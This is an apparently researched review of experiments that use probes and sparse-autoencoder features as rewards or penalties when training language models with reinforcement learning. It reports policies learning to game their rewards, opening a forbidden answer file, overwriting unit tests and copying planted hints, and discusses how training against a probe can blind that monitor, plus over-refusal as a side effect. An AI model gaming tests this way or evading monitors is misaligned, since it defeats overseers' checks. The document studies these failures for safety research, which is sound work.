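In a November 2026 preprint, Fel and colleagues tested feature penalties on a version of Countdown in which the policy, Qwen3.5-9B, acts as an agent. It opens a file containing the numbers and submits expressions until one reaches the target. The prompt gives only an interval that contains the target and forbids opening a second file, which contains the target itself. A solution on attempt $n$ earns $0.8 + 0.2/n$, which is 1 on the first attempt and 0.85 on the fourth, and a failure earns 0. This task reward does not penalize opening the second file.

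The target is always the lowest number in the interval, so a policy can also earn the full reward by learning this pattern. This is permitted and counts as solving the problem honestly, so the honest solve rate does not measure arithmetic ability alone.

The penalty needs a direction that represents cheating, which Fel and colleagues estimated in two ways. First, they trained a logistic probe on the base model's rollouts to tell forbidden tool calls from permitted ones. Second, they computed a difference-of-means direction from synthetic correct and cheating solutions to ordinary software tasks, none of which were Countdown problems.

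The two estimates can disagree on the same data. Suppose cheating raises neuron 1 by one unit and doesn't change neuron 2, but the random variation in the two neurons has a correlation of 0.8. The difference-of-means direction is (1, 0). The best linear classifier uses weights proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting neuron 2 cancels much of the noise in neuron 1. It detects cheating more accurately, but its score also depends on neuron 2, which cheating doesn't affect. This is harmless in a detector, but when the score is used in a reward, training also acts on neuron 2.

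For each rollout, Fel and colleagues take the highest score of any token at layer 19. They then standardise these scores within the group of 32 rollouts, as GRPO does with rewards. The penalised reward is

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_g s_i, \qquad \lambda_g = 0.4 \cdot \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\sigma_g(r)}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the standardised score, $\sigma_g(r)$ is the standard deviation of the group's task rewards and $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ is its value at the start of training.

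Standardising the probe scores makes the penalty strongest when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the probe gives every peeking rollout one score and every other rollout a different one, and $\lambda_g$ is 0.4. If 5 of the 32 rollouts peek, a successful peek earns 0.07 and an honest failure earns 0.17. If 16 peek, a successful peek earns 0.6 and an honest failure 0.4. The two rewards are equal when 20% of rollouts peek. The policy started below that threshold, peeking about 15% of the time, so an honest failure would initially earn more than a successful peek.

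The penalty is also zero when every rollout in a group earns the same task reward. This prevents small differences in the probe's scores from driving an update on their own, as they otherwise would under GRPO. It also means the method would not correct a policy that already peeks every time and always succeeds.

### Three places to read the score

Fel and colleagues compared three versions of the penalty. The first computes the score from the current policy's activations and blocks the gradient through the score. The second computes it the same way but lets the gradient through. The third runs the policy's rollouts through a separate model with fixed weights, as Prasad and colleagues did when they trained a policy against hallucinations. In Countdown, the fixed model was Qwen3.6-35B, a much larger model with its own version of the direction, rather than a copy of the policy.

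Within ten updates, ordinary GRPO raised peeking from about 15% to 100%, and honest solving fell to zero. A penalty on a random direction gave the same result, so adding noise to the reward doesn't prevent hacking. All the feature penalties suppressed peeking within about ten updates, and by the end of training the policies solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. These are averages over three seeds. The penalties did no visible harm here, although the permitted shortcut to full reward must have helped.

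The effect carried over to a task the policies had not trained on. Fel and colleagues gave them 512 easy chess puzzles and a forbidden file containing the best move.

| Policy | Opened the file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary GRPO on Countdown | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty read from the policy, with or without gradients | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty read from Qwen3.6-35B | at most 0.4% | 71% |

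This is good evidence that the policies learned something broader than avoiding one file name. But in both tasks the answer is hidden in a forbidden file, so it doesn't show that the penalty would prevent other kinds of cheating. Fel and colleagues also treat the frozen reader's better results as a reason to prefer freezing the reader, but the 35-billion-parameter model may simply have been a better judge of cheating than the 9-billion-parameter policy. Testing a frozen copy of the policy would have separated the effect of freezing from the effect of using a different model.

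The three versions differed more in their effect on the probe's accuracy. Fel and colleagues ran a fixed set of base-model rollouts through each trained policy and applied the original probe to the new activations. Before training, the probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted calls, was 0.98. After 150 updates with gradients through the score, it was 0.57, close to guessing. In the other two versions, it was 0.87 to 0.90. A new linear probe trained on the updated activations scored 0.97 or 0.98 in every case, so the information was still easy to read from the activations.

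A fall from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90 is smaller, but it means the probe made at least five times as many errors. Much of the loss may come from 150 updates of reinforcement learning in general, rather than from training against the score. Probe accuracy fell about as much for the policy whose penalty came from Qwen3.6-35B, although that policy's reward never used its own activations. The test also uses old text, so it shows whether the policy's activations still reveal a familiar kind of cheating, but not whether the probe would recognise a new kind.

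### Discarding rollouts instead of penalising them

A simpler defence is to remove cheating rollouts before computing the advantages. In Countdown, this removed every rollout that opened the forbidden file, but it worked in only one of three seeds. A discarded rollout has an advantage of 0, so no update makes it less likely, whereas a large enough penalty gives it a negative advantage. Updates on the remaining rollouts can still make cheating more likely if they reinforce something that accompanies it. Fel and colleagues don't identify the cause of the failures, but *Steering RL Training* found evidence of this indirect effect.

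The benchmark calls this method "screening". The researchers trained each policy with GRPO for 200 steps, using three seeds per setting. Without any defence, the policy found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. After training, these policies hacked 79% of the test problems, even though the test function had a different name than in training. In another 14% of cases, they solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. Before training, the model tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of its answers.

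With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about 0% and screening allowed 0.9%. The researchers had expected 0% from both. The monitor flagged only answers that failed the real tests, so correct answers that also overwrote the tests with fake ones stayed in the update, and they became more common under screening. The penalty missed these answers too, but it trained the model against the flagged answers, which also contained fake tests. This seems to have discouraged fake tests in general.

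Models trained with either method then programmed better than models trained in an environment without the loophole. The researchers found this surprising and could not explain it. One of their suggestions is that trying to influence the tests goes along with poor reasoning, so discouraging it also removes weak answers.

The benchmark also included a logistic probe on layer 34, which had an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out data. The researchers used it as a yes-or-no flag, without passing gradients through it. With the penalty, all three runs ended with 0% hacking, and none had more than three hacks during training. With screening, one of the three runs learned to hack. A third monitor, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, caught roughly 85% to 95% of hacks but was right only about half the time during training. Using it for the penalty still gave some protection, but two of the three runs with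 screening learned to hack. It also hurt coding ability more than the probe did with both methods.

### Accuracy and luck

To isolate the effect of accuracy, the researchers flipped some of the perfect monitor's labels to create monitors that were 90% and 70% accurate. Policies trained with less accurate monitors were worse at coding. Across all runs, the correlation between a monitor's accuracy during training and the policy's final coding score was 0.75 with penalties and 0.83 with screening. A mistaken penalty lowers the advantage of every token in an honest answer, including the correct steps, while mistaken screening only discards the answer. At equal accuracy, screened policies scored an average of 2.3 points higher than penalized ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 4.3.

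A detector's accuracy did not reliably predict how much hacking occurred when it was used as a penalty. The probe was right about 80% of the time during training, and runs penalized with it showed no hacking, while runs penalized with the 90% accurate monitor averaged 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may react to early signs of hacking. But the 15% is an average of only three seeds, one that learned the hack and two that largely didn't, so the difference could be chance.

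Most runs either suppressed hacking completely or ended with the policy hacking 40% to 60% of the time. An average over seeds is therefore unlike almost every individual run, and one lucky seed can make a weak method look perfect. Across five monitors with three seeds each, hacking exceeded 20% in four of the fifteen screening runs and one of the fifteen penalty runs, a gap that would often arise by chance. The case for penalties over screening rests more on the Countdown result, which also favors penalties.

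More runs have since produced less favourable results. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that naive probe penalties gave only limited protection against reward hacking.

### Penalising harmful answers

Fel and colleagues tested the effect of gradients more directly in a second experiment with two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals removed. The harmfulness score was the whole reward, and a KL term kept the policy close to a teacher model. The frozen reader was a true copy of the starting model.

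They compared this reward with a method from Libon and colleagues, which puts a harmfulness probe directly into the training loss and lets gradients flow through it. They also ran DPO on response pairs ranked by a separate harmfulness judge. The table shows results on prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoints. Harm is scored from 0 to 1, and the safe prompts are harmless questions that sound dangerous.

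| Method | Harm, Mistral | Harm, Llama | Safe prompts answered, Mistral | Safe prompts answered, Llama | Original probe's AUROC, Mistral | Original probe's AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.72 | 91% | 89% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| DPO with a judge | 0.38 | 0.52 | 91% | 90% | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Probe in the loss, with gradients | 0.21 | 0.30 | 91% | 86% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
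| Reward read from the policy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 72% | 73% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Reward read from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.03 | 67% | 81% | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The rewards reduced harm the most and left the probe almost intact, but they also made the policies refuse more. Fel and colleagues describe the increase as "a few more refusals". On these prompts, the refusal rate of Mistral with the frozen reader rose from 9% to 33% on safe questions. Each configuration had only one seed.

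Putting a probe in the loss differs in several ways from putting a score in the reward, so Fel and colleagues added a control. They took a policy trained with a loss computed on the frozen copy and added a term that passed gradients through the original probe on the policy's own activations. The added term lowered the probe's AUROC after training by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. The same probe used as a reward, without gradients, kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86.

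The choice of direction mattered more here than in Countdown. One test forces the model to begin its answer to a harmful request with compliant words. Harm was 0.04 on Mistral and 0.02 on Llama with a difference-of-means reward, but above 0.3 on both with a linear probe as the reward. This fits the two-neuron example, in which the direction that best detects a concept differs from the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

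Credit within the answer mattered too. Each token received a penalty for the harm in the text that followed, with later tokens discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k f_{t+k}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, harm ten tokens later counts for about a third as much as harm at the current token. Discounts with horizons of about 1 to 10 tokens gave median harm scores of 0.02 to 0.07, compared with 0.09 to 0.19 for a horizon of 100 tokens. Longer horizons spread the penalty over the opening of the answer, including words the policy had not chosen.

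Longer training made the refusals much worse, which shows that a policy can become less useful while its probe still works. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, the frozen reader's harm scores were still low and the original probe still had AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.86. But the policies answered only 40% and 58% of the safe prompts, and their replies to harmful prompts had become long moralising passages or strings of refusal phrases.

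### Behaviour that no single answer shows

A penalty on individual answers works only if the behaviour is visible in them. Fel and colleagues found a case where it isn't. OLMo 3, an open model, becomes more sycophantic during DPO and gives up correct answers more often when a user objects, yet an automated judge rated fewer than 1% of the training answers as sycophantic. In most of the pairs, the preferred answer comes from a large model and the rejected one from a small model, and the large model is over ten times as sycophantic. The policy apparently learns this difference from the pairs as a whole.

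Penalising answers by a sycophancy score worked no better than lowering the learning rate. It reduced sycophancy only to the extent that it also reduced what the policy learned from the data. Removing suspicious pairs had the same problem.

A different kind of penalty did work. It leaves the scores of answers alone and acts on how much the model's preference depends on the sycophancy direction $v$:

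$$\omega = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\langle \nabla s(z), v\rangle \, \langle z, v\rangle\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the margin by which the policy prefers the chosen answer, and $\nabla s(z)$ measures how that margin responds to small changes in the hidden state $z$. If the hidden state has a sycophancy value of 2 and the margin rises by 0.3 for each unit of sycophancy, the penalty is $(0.3 \times 2)^2 = 0.36$. The penalty is zero if the margin doesn't respond to sycophancy, even when the activations represent it strongly.

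With this term in the loss, sycophancy stayed at its pre-DPO level, while benchmark scores rose about as much as in ordinary training. The method worked on models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the original direction's AUROC for sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, a much smaller drop than in the harmfulness runs with gradients.

### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

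Fel's and Prasad's teams both work at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for shaping models through their internal representations. Its research has drawn objections. According to *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, many people in AI safety regard any use of interpretability in training as "the most forbidden technique".

Critics argue that a probe's reading is good evidence about a model because nobody has trained the model to change it. Once training pushes the reading down, a low reading could mean either that the behaviour has gone or that the probe no longer detects it. Developers would then lose an independent check on the model and might not notice.

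Goodfire's February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, accepts part of this criticism and agrees that sending gradients through a probe to remove a behaviour spoils the probe and leaves the behaviour in place. The measurements support only the claim about the probe. In Countdown, the probe fell to 0.57, but peeking still disappeared. In the harmfulness runs, harm fell substantially while the probe failed, so a spoiled probe doesn't prove that the behaviour survived.

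Goodfire's main defence is to run its reward probes on a frozen model. Prasad and colleagues add that their probes, trained on the base model, worked equally well on the trained policy's activations. But in direct comparisons, freezing did little to preserve the probe. In both the Countdown and harmfulness runs, the original probe ended up about as accurate whether the score was read from the changing policy without gradients or from a frozen model.

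The explanation that no gradient passes through the probe has much better support. In both experiments, the original probe lost most of its accuracy only when gradients reached the activations it read, and the added-gradient control makes other causes unlikely. The evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly from runs of 50 to 150 updates. Fel and colleagues warn that longer training may degrade a probe even with a frozen reader, and they leave frontier-scale training as an open question. In their long runs, the probe at layer 19 remained accurate, but probes in the final layers of Mistral lost more accuracy.

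Taken alone, Goodfire's weakest defence is that developers can monitor with probes that training never optimises. In some harmfulness runs with gradients, the researchers replaced the training probe after every update, so the original probe was no longer the target. Its AUROC still fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, about the same as when it stayed in the loss. Keeping a second probe for the same concept out of training doesn't protect that probe if training changes the activations both probes read.

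*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* leaves open whether using model internals in frontier training would do more good than harm, but argues that failing to find out would be a mistake. The post also describes the immediate risk and benefit as small, because the methods would be very awkward to fit into current training systems.

Goodfire also proposes training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with a different set. It is unclear how different the two sets would have to be. In the harmfulness runs with gradients, the loss acted on layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, so a monitor at another layer would often have failed too. Probes retrained after training recovered the concept, but retraining them requires fresh labels and access to the finished model. Neither Goodfire study trained with probes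 and then tested the resulting model with an unrelated interpretability method.

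## How reproductions and independent tests compare

Nearly all the results on feature rewards come from the teams that designed the experiments. Outsiders can check these results in several ways. A rerun uses the original code, data and model to test whether new random seeds give a similar number. A reimplementation applies the same method to another model and can show that a result depended on the original model. A conceptual test tries the same idea with a different model, labels and task, so the original result may still be right even if the test fails.

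No one seems to have published an independent rerun of the hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues. Two smaller experiments would be easier to rerun. Yeung and Ramaswamy published the code for their Countdown project, and the developer of the SAE experiment on GSM8K released the code, the SAE and the trained weights. No one else seems to have rerun either experiment.

Reimplementations are also rare. Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated only part of their own project on a larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters. They read the probe and used it to select answers, but didn't train the larger model on the probe's score. The larger model also behaved differently, with several answers in under 0.1% of its rollouts, compared with 87% of the smaller model's.

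*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a better example of an outside reimplementation, although the two methods it tested don't use features. One rewards agreement with the majority answer, and the other trains on a single problem. Both improved Qwen models, as earlier papers had reported, but with few exceptions they didn't improve Llama or OLMo models.

The remaining studies are conceptual tests. Fel and colleagues tried frozen-model rewards on new tasks, but they work at Goodfire, the same company as Prasad's team. The Countdown project, the SAE experiment and the *Steering RL Training* benchmark come from outside Goodfire. A later paper by Wong, Engels and Nanda found that probe penalties gave only limited protection, but it shares authors with the benchmark, so it isn't an independent check of it.

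### The studies side by side

The table covers the experiments that used a probe or SAE features as a reward or penalty in reinforcement learning. In every row, the team that ran the experiment also checked the result.

| Study | Policy | Task | Signal | Activations read from | Credit | Controls | Seeds | Headline result | Checked with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | False claims in long answers | Attention probes | Original model, frozen | Per correction | Untrained model with the same monitoring | Up to 3 | 58% fewer hallucinations, with monitoring | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
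| Yeung and Ramaswamy | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Countdown | Linear probe, whole reward | Copy of the latest policy | Per answer | Same start, trained on the verifier | 1 | Accuracy 29% → 7% | Exact verifier |
| Independent developer (SAE experiment) | Qwen3.5 4B | GSM8K | 20 SAE features plus outcome | Current policy | Per token | Outcome-only run with other settings | 1 | Accuracy 64% → 83% | Known answers |
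| Fel and colleagues | Qwen3.5 9B | Countdown with a forbidden file | Penalty on a cheating direction | Policy, or Qwen3.6 35B | Per answer | Task reward alone; random direction | 3 | Peeking almost eliminated | File access and exact answers |
| Fel and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Harmful requests | Harmfulness score, whole reward | Policy, or frozen copy | Per token | DPO; probe in the loss | 1 | Harm 0.73 → 0.01 on Mistral | Harm score from 0 to 1 |
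| *Steering RL Training* | Qwen3 4B | LeetCode with a loophole | Linear probe, yes-or-no penalty | Qwen3 4B | Per answer | No defence; perfect monitor | 3 | Hacking 79% → 0% | The real tests |

Runs within the same study are the safest to compare. For example, Yeung and Ramaswamy's runs with probe and verifier rewards started from the same model and lasted the same number of steps.

The two penalty experiments are the closest match between studies. Both keep the task reward, use three seeds and include undefended runs in which the policy learns to cheat. Both show that a probe penalty can suppress a loophole, but the sizes of the reductions aren't comparable because Fel's undefended policy learned to cheat much faster than the LeetCode one.

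The solve rates in the two Countdown rows measure different skills. Yeung and Ramaswamy's policy has to do arithmetic, while Fel's can get the full reward through a permitted shortcut.

The 58% reduction in hallucinations can't be compared with any of the accuracies, because it is a relative reduction and describes a whole system in which probes flag doubtful claims, the policy writes up to 32 corrections for each, and the best one goes into the text. Prasad and colleagues attribute 10 of the 58 points to the policy's own answers becoming more accurate, 13 to the corrections themselves, and 35 to the effect of inserted corrections on what the model writes next. The untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so about half of the full reduction can be achieved without any reinforcement learning.

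### Gains from random rewards

A policy can also improve for reasons unrelated to its reward. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the verifier's score with other rewards, including a coin flip. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
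| The majority answer of the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The Llama and OLMo models tested mostly gained little from the uninformative rewards, or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning and predicts the output, since it can't run the code. This unusual behavior helps explain why its results differed. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest.

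Coin-flip training raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed the same within each group, answers with code and answers without it, this shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. Before this training, the model also improved by 15 points when Shao and colleagues made it begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python."

It is less obvious why coin flips should push a policy in any consistent direction, since their advantages average zero. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move the policy. For each token, GRPO maximises

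$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The limit $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. A positive advantage stops raising the token's probability once $\rho$ is above $1+\varepsilon$, and a negative one stops lowering it once $\rho$ is below $1-\varepsilon$.

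If a token starts with a probability of 0.9, its upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never blocks an increase. Its lower limit is 0.72, below which clipping blocks further decreases but still allows increases. Random rewards therefore push this token up on average. A token that starts at 0.1 can reach both of its limits, 0.08 and 0.12, so the two effects can offset each other. As a result, the policy drifts towards what it already tends to write, which for this model includes code.

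When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady increase in code disappeared. But accuracy in those runs rose or fell depending on the seed, so the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards the initially more likely action, while plain REINFORCE did not.

Another study, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), argues instead that the gains arose because Qwen2.5 had seen the test problems during pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao's own results on the AIME 2025 competition, written after the models' training data ended, also support this explanation.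 The correct reward had a clear advantage, and the others changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy. *Checking the Checkers* also describes an argument that the clipping bias is too small to produce learning and that stronger models gain more, including some outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

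The input can affect results even when the reward contains no information. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a policy trained with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. Results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens, and this pattern appeared in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly connects several surprising results in this field to how well the model already suits the task.

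### Baselines that are too low

A reported gain also depends on the baseline score. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. In most of the papers, the baseline was well below those results. In several, the trained model scored lower than a properly evaluated untrained one. They suspect that the low baselines came from wrong prompt formats, poor answer extraction, unsuitable sampling temperatures and tight length limits. Training can correct for all of these without improving the model's reasoning.

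Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores about 64% on MATH-500 in standardised evaluations, but Shao and colleagues reported a starting score of 49.4%. After they trained it with random rewards, it scored 70.8%, which would be a gain of about 7 points over the higher baseline instead of about 21 over their own.

That calculation may understate the gains. As a reader pointed out on LessWrong, a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score by the same 15 points. Chandak and colleagues did not evaluate the trained models themselves, so their comparison shows that the size of the gains is uncertain, not that there were none. Changing the prompt alone can move scores this much. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same untrained model's accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

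Both problems affect the SAE experiment on GSM8K. The policy was Qwen3.5-4B, and the developer did not train it with random rewards or randomly chosen features. Without such runs, we can't tell how much of the 19-point gain depended on these particular features, or on the reward containing any information at all. *Spurious Rewards* doesn't settle this, because Qwen3.5-4B is newer than the models it tested and may respond differently.

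The untrained model scored 88% in chat format, 5 points above the trained model's score. The sampling error is also about 5 points, so there is no evidence that training beat a well-prompted baseline. The developer used a bare prompt instead because the features came from answers in that format, and under the chat format their combined score stayed negative for 200 steps. A fair rerun would have to select the features again from chat-format answers.

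Training also cut answers off after 256 tokens, so the policy may have gained accuracy by learning to finish sooner. On MATH-500, the trained model scored 18.2%, close to its baseline. The accuracy gain may therefore have come from changes in format or length that help on only one kind of problem, or the features may only be useful for grade-school arithmetic.

### Two small studies of measurement

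Two self-published experiments on LessWrong show that measurements can easily mislead. Each used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with one seed, so they are best read as demonstrations.

In the first, the policy evaluated expressions such as 25 − 12 − 18. A bug planted in the verifier made it also accept the result of treating every minus as a plus (here, 55 instead of −5). The policy never found this exploit by itself. The developer then made the problems longer, put the wrong value in the prompt as a hint, and added an example that copied the hint. Within about five steps, the policy copied the hint every time and its true accuracy fell from 64% to 0%.

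A linear probe detected the copying with an AUROC of 0.998, but a program that compared the answer with the hint detected every case. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Before the policy began its answer, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565, too low to give useful early warning. The developer then required at least four lines of working, hoping for a subtler hack that only a probe could detect. No such hack appeared, and true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

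Experiments with probe penalties need a simple check of the output as a control. In Fel's Countdown task, for instance, a program can detect whether the policy opened the forbidden file, so a developer facing that problem wouldn't need a probe. The task is still useful for studying how training affects a probe.

The second experiment trained policies on GSM8K with three rules for finding the model's answer. The lenient rule accepted the right number anywhere in the text, another took the last number, and the strict rule took only a number inside answer tags. In a separate test on 500 answers, the last-number rule agreed best with a language-model judge. The table shows results for each trained policy under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and under sampling, which draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

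| Rule used for the reward | Judge's accuracy, greedy | Last-number accuracy, sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Lenient | 46.0% | 34.3% |
| Last number | 32.0% | 32.5% |
| Strict tags | 48.0% | 28.2% |

Training with the last-number rule appears to lower the score by 14 points in one column and raise it by 6 in the other. With 50 test questions, the 14-point loss has a sampling error of up to 10 points, so it may be due to chance. The policy trained with strict tags ranks first in one column and last among the trained policies in the other.

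### Controls for a claimed gain

The most important control for any feature signal that supplements a verifier is an outcome-only run with the same settings, which shows how much ordinary training would have improved the model. Beating this control doesn't show that the features matter, since any extra term changes the size and noise of the updates. To test whether they do, a researcher can shuffle the feature scores among rollouts, which keeps their distribution but breaks their connection to the text.

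A format-only reward tests whether the policy has improved just by learning to present its answers properly. Chen and colleagues included one for comparison when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions it had written itself. On linear equations, accuracy rose from 44% to 60% with their method and to 55.3% with the format reward, so formatting could account for over two-thirds of the gain. On multiplication, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% with their method and to 82.6% with the format reward, so formatting could account for less than a quarter of the gain. They averaged three runs per method, which is better than what most of the studies in the table above did.

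Chen and colleagues also reported the best test accuracy during 100 steps. This favours trained models over the untrained model, which has only one measurement, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. The format-only run has the same advantage, so comparing the two rewards is fairer than comparing either with the untrained model. Choosing the checkpoint on separate validation questions avoids the problem.

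Comparisons should also test the untrained model with its recommended prompt, temperature and length limit, adding a few worked examples if it has trouble following the format. The test problems should be newer than the model or newly generated. Random rewards have worked much better on Qwen than on most other models, so at least one trained model should come from another family.

### A specification for a decisive reproduction

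The SAE claim is the easiest to test properly, because a program can check the answers. A decisive test would be to train one Qwen model and one OLMo model of about 7 billion parameters on newly generated word problems, with six rewards.

| Reward | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | How much does ordinary training gain? |
| Outcome plus feature score, per answer | Do the features add anything? |
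| Outcome plus feature scores, per token | Does token-level credit add more? |
| Outcome plus shuffled token scores | Would noise of the same size do as well? |
| Feature score only | Does the signal work without a verifier? |
| Coin flip | Does this model improve under any reward? |

Every run should use the same prompts, number of rollouts, length limit and number of updates. Each reward should also get the same learning-rate search on validation questions, since a change of learning rate probably produced much of the original SAE gain. A PRIME step took 28% longer than an outcome-only step, so the results should also include a comparison at equal GPU time.

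The number of seeds needed depends on how much runs vary. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, the difference between two averages of eight runs has a standard error of 1 point, and a real 3-point gain would be easy to detect. With three seeds, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the same gain could be chance. Testing six rewards on two models with eight seeds each takes 96 runs. A smaller version could use eight seeds for the outcome-only, token-level and shuffled rewards and three for the others, for a total of 66 runs.

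The final test needs about 2,000 unseen problems to keep the sampling error of a single run near 1 percentage point. The grader should be a separate program from the one that computes the reward, and people who don't know which reward was used to train the model should check a few hundred of the grader's decisions. The results should include both greedy and sampled accuracy. An improvement could be credited to token-level features if they led to higher accuracy than both the outcome-only and the shuffled rewards in both model families.

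The hallucination experiment needs a different design because an outcome reward is so expensive there. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 steps with Gemini and web search as the reward would cost $344,064, compared with about $3,818 for the probes. A cheaper control would train the policy directly on the labelled corrections used to train the probes. A second control would shuffle the probe scores. The researchers should report results for both the trained policy and the untrained model, with and without monitoring.

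Prasad and colleagues audited their labels by hand, but their evaluation reused the prompts and tools that produced the training labels. A rerun should use a grader from another model family with its own search tools, and have people fact-check a random sample. It also needs enough seeds to find occasional failures. If the policy learned to exploit the probe in one run out of four, a test with three seeds would miss the problem 42% of the time, and a test with eight would miss it 10% of the time.
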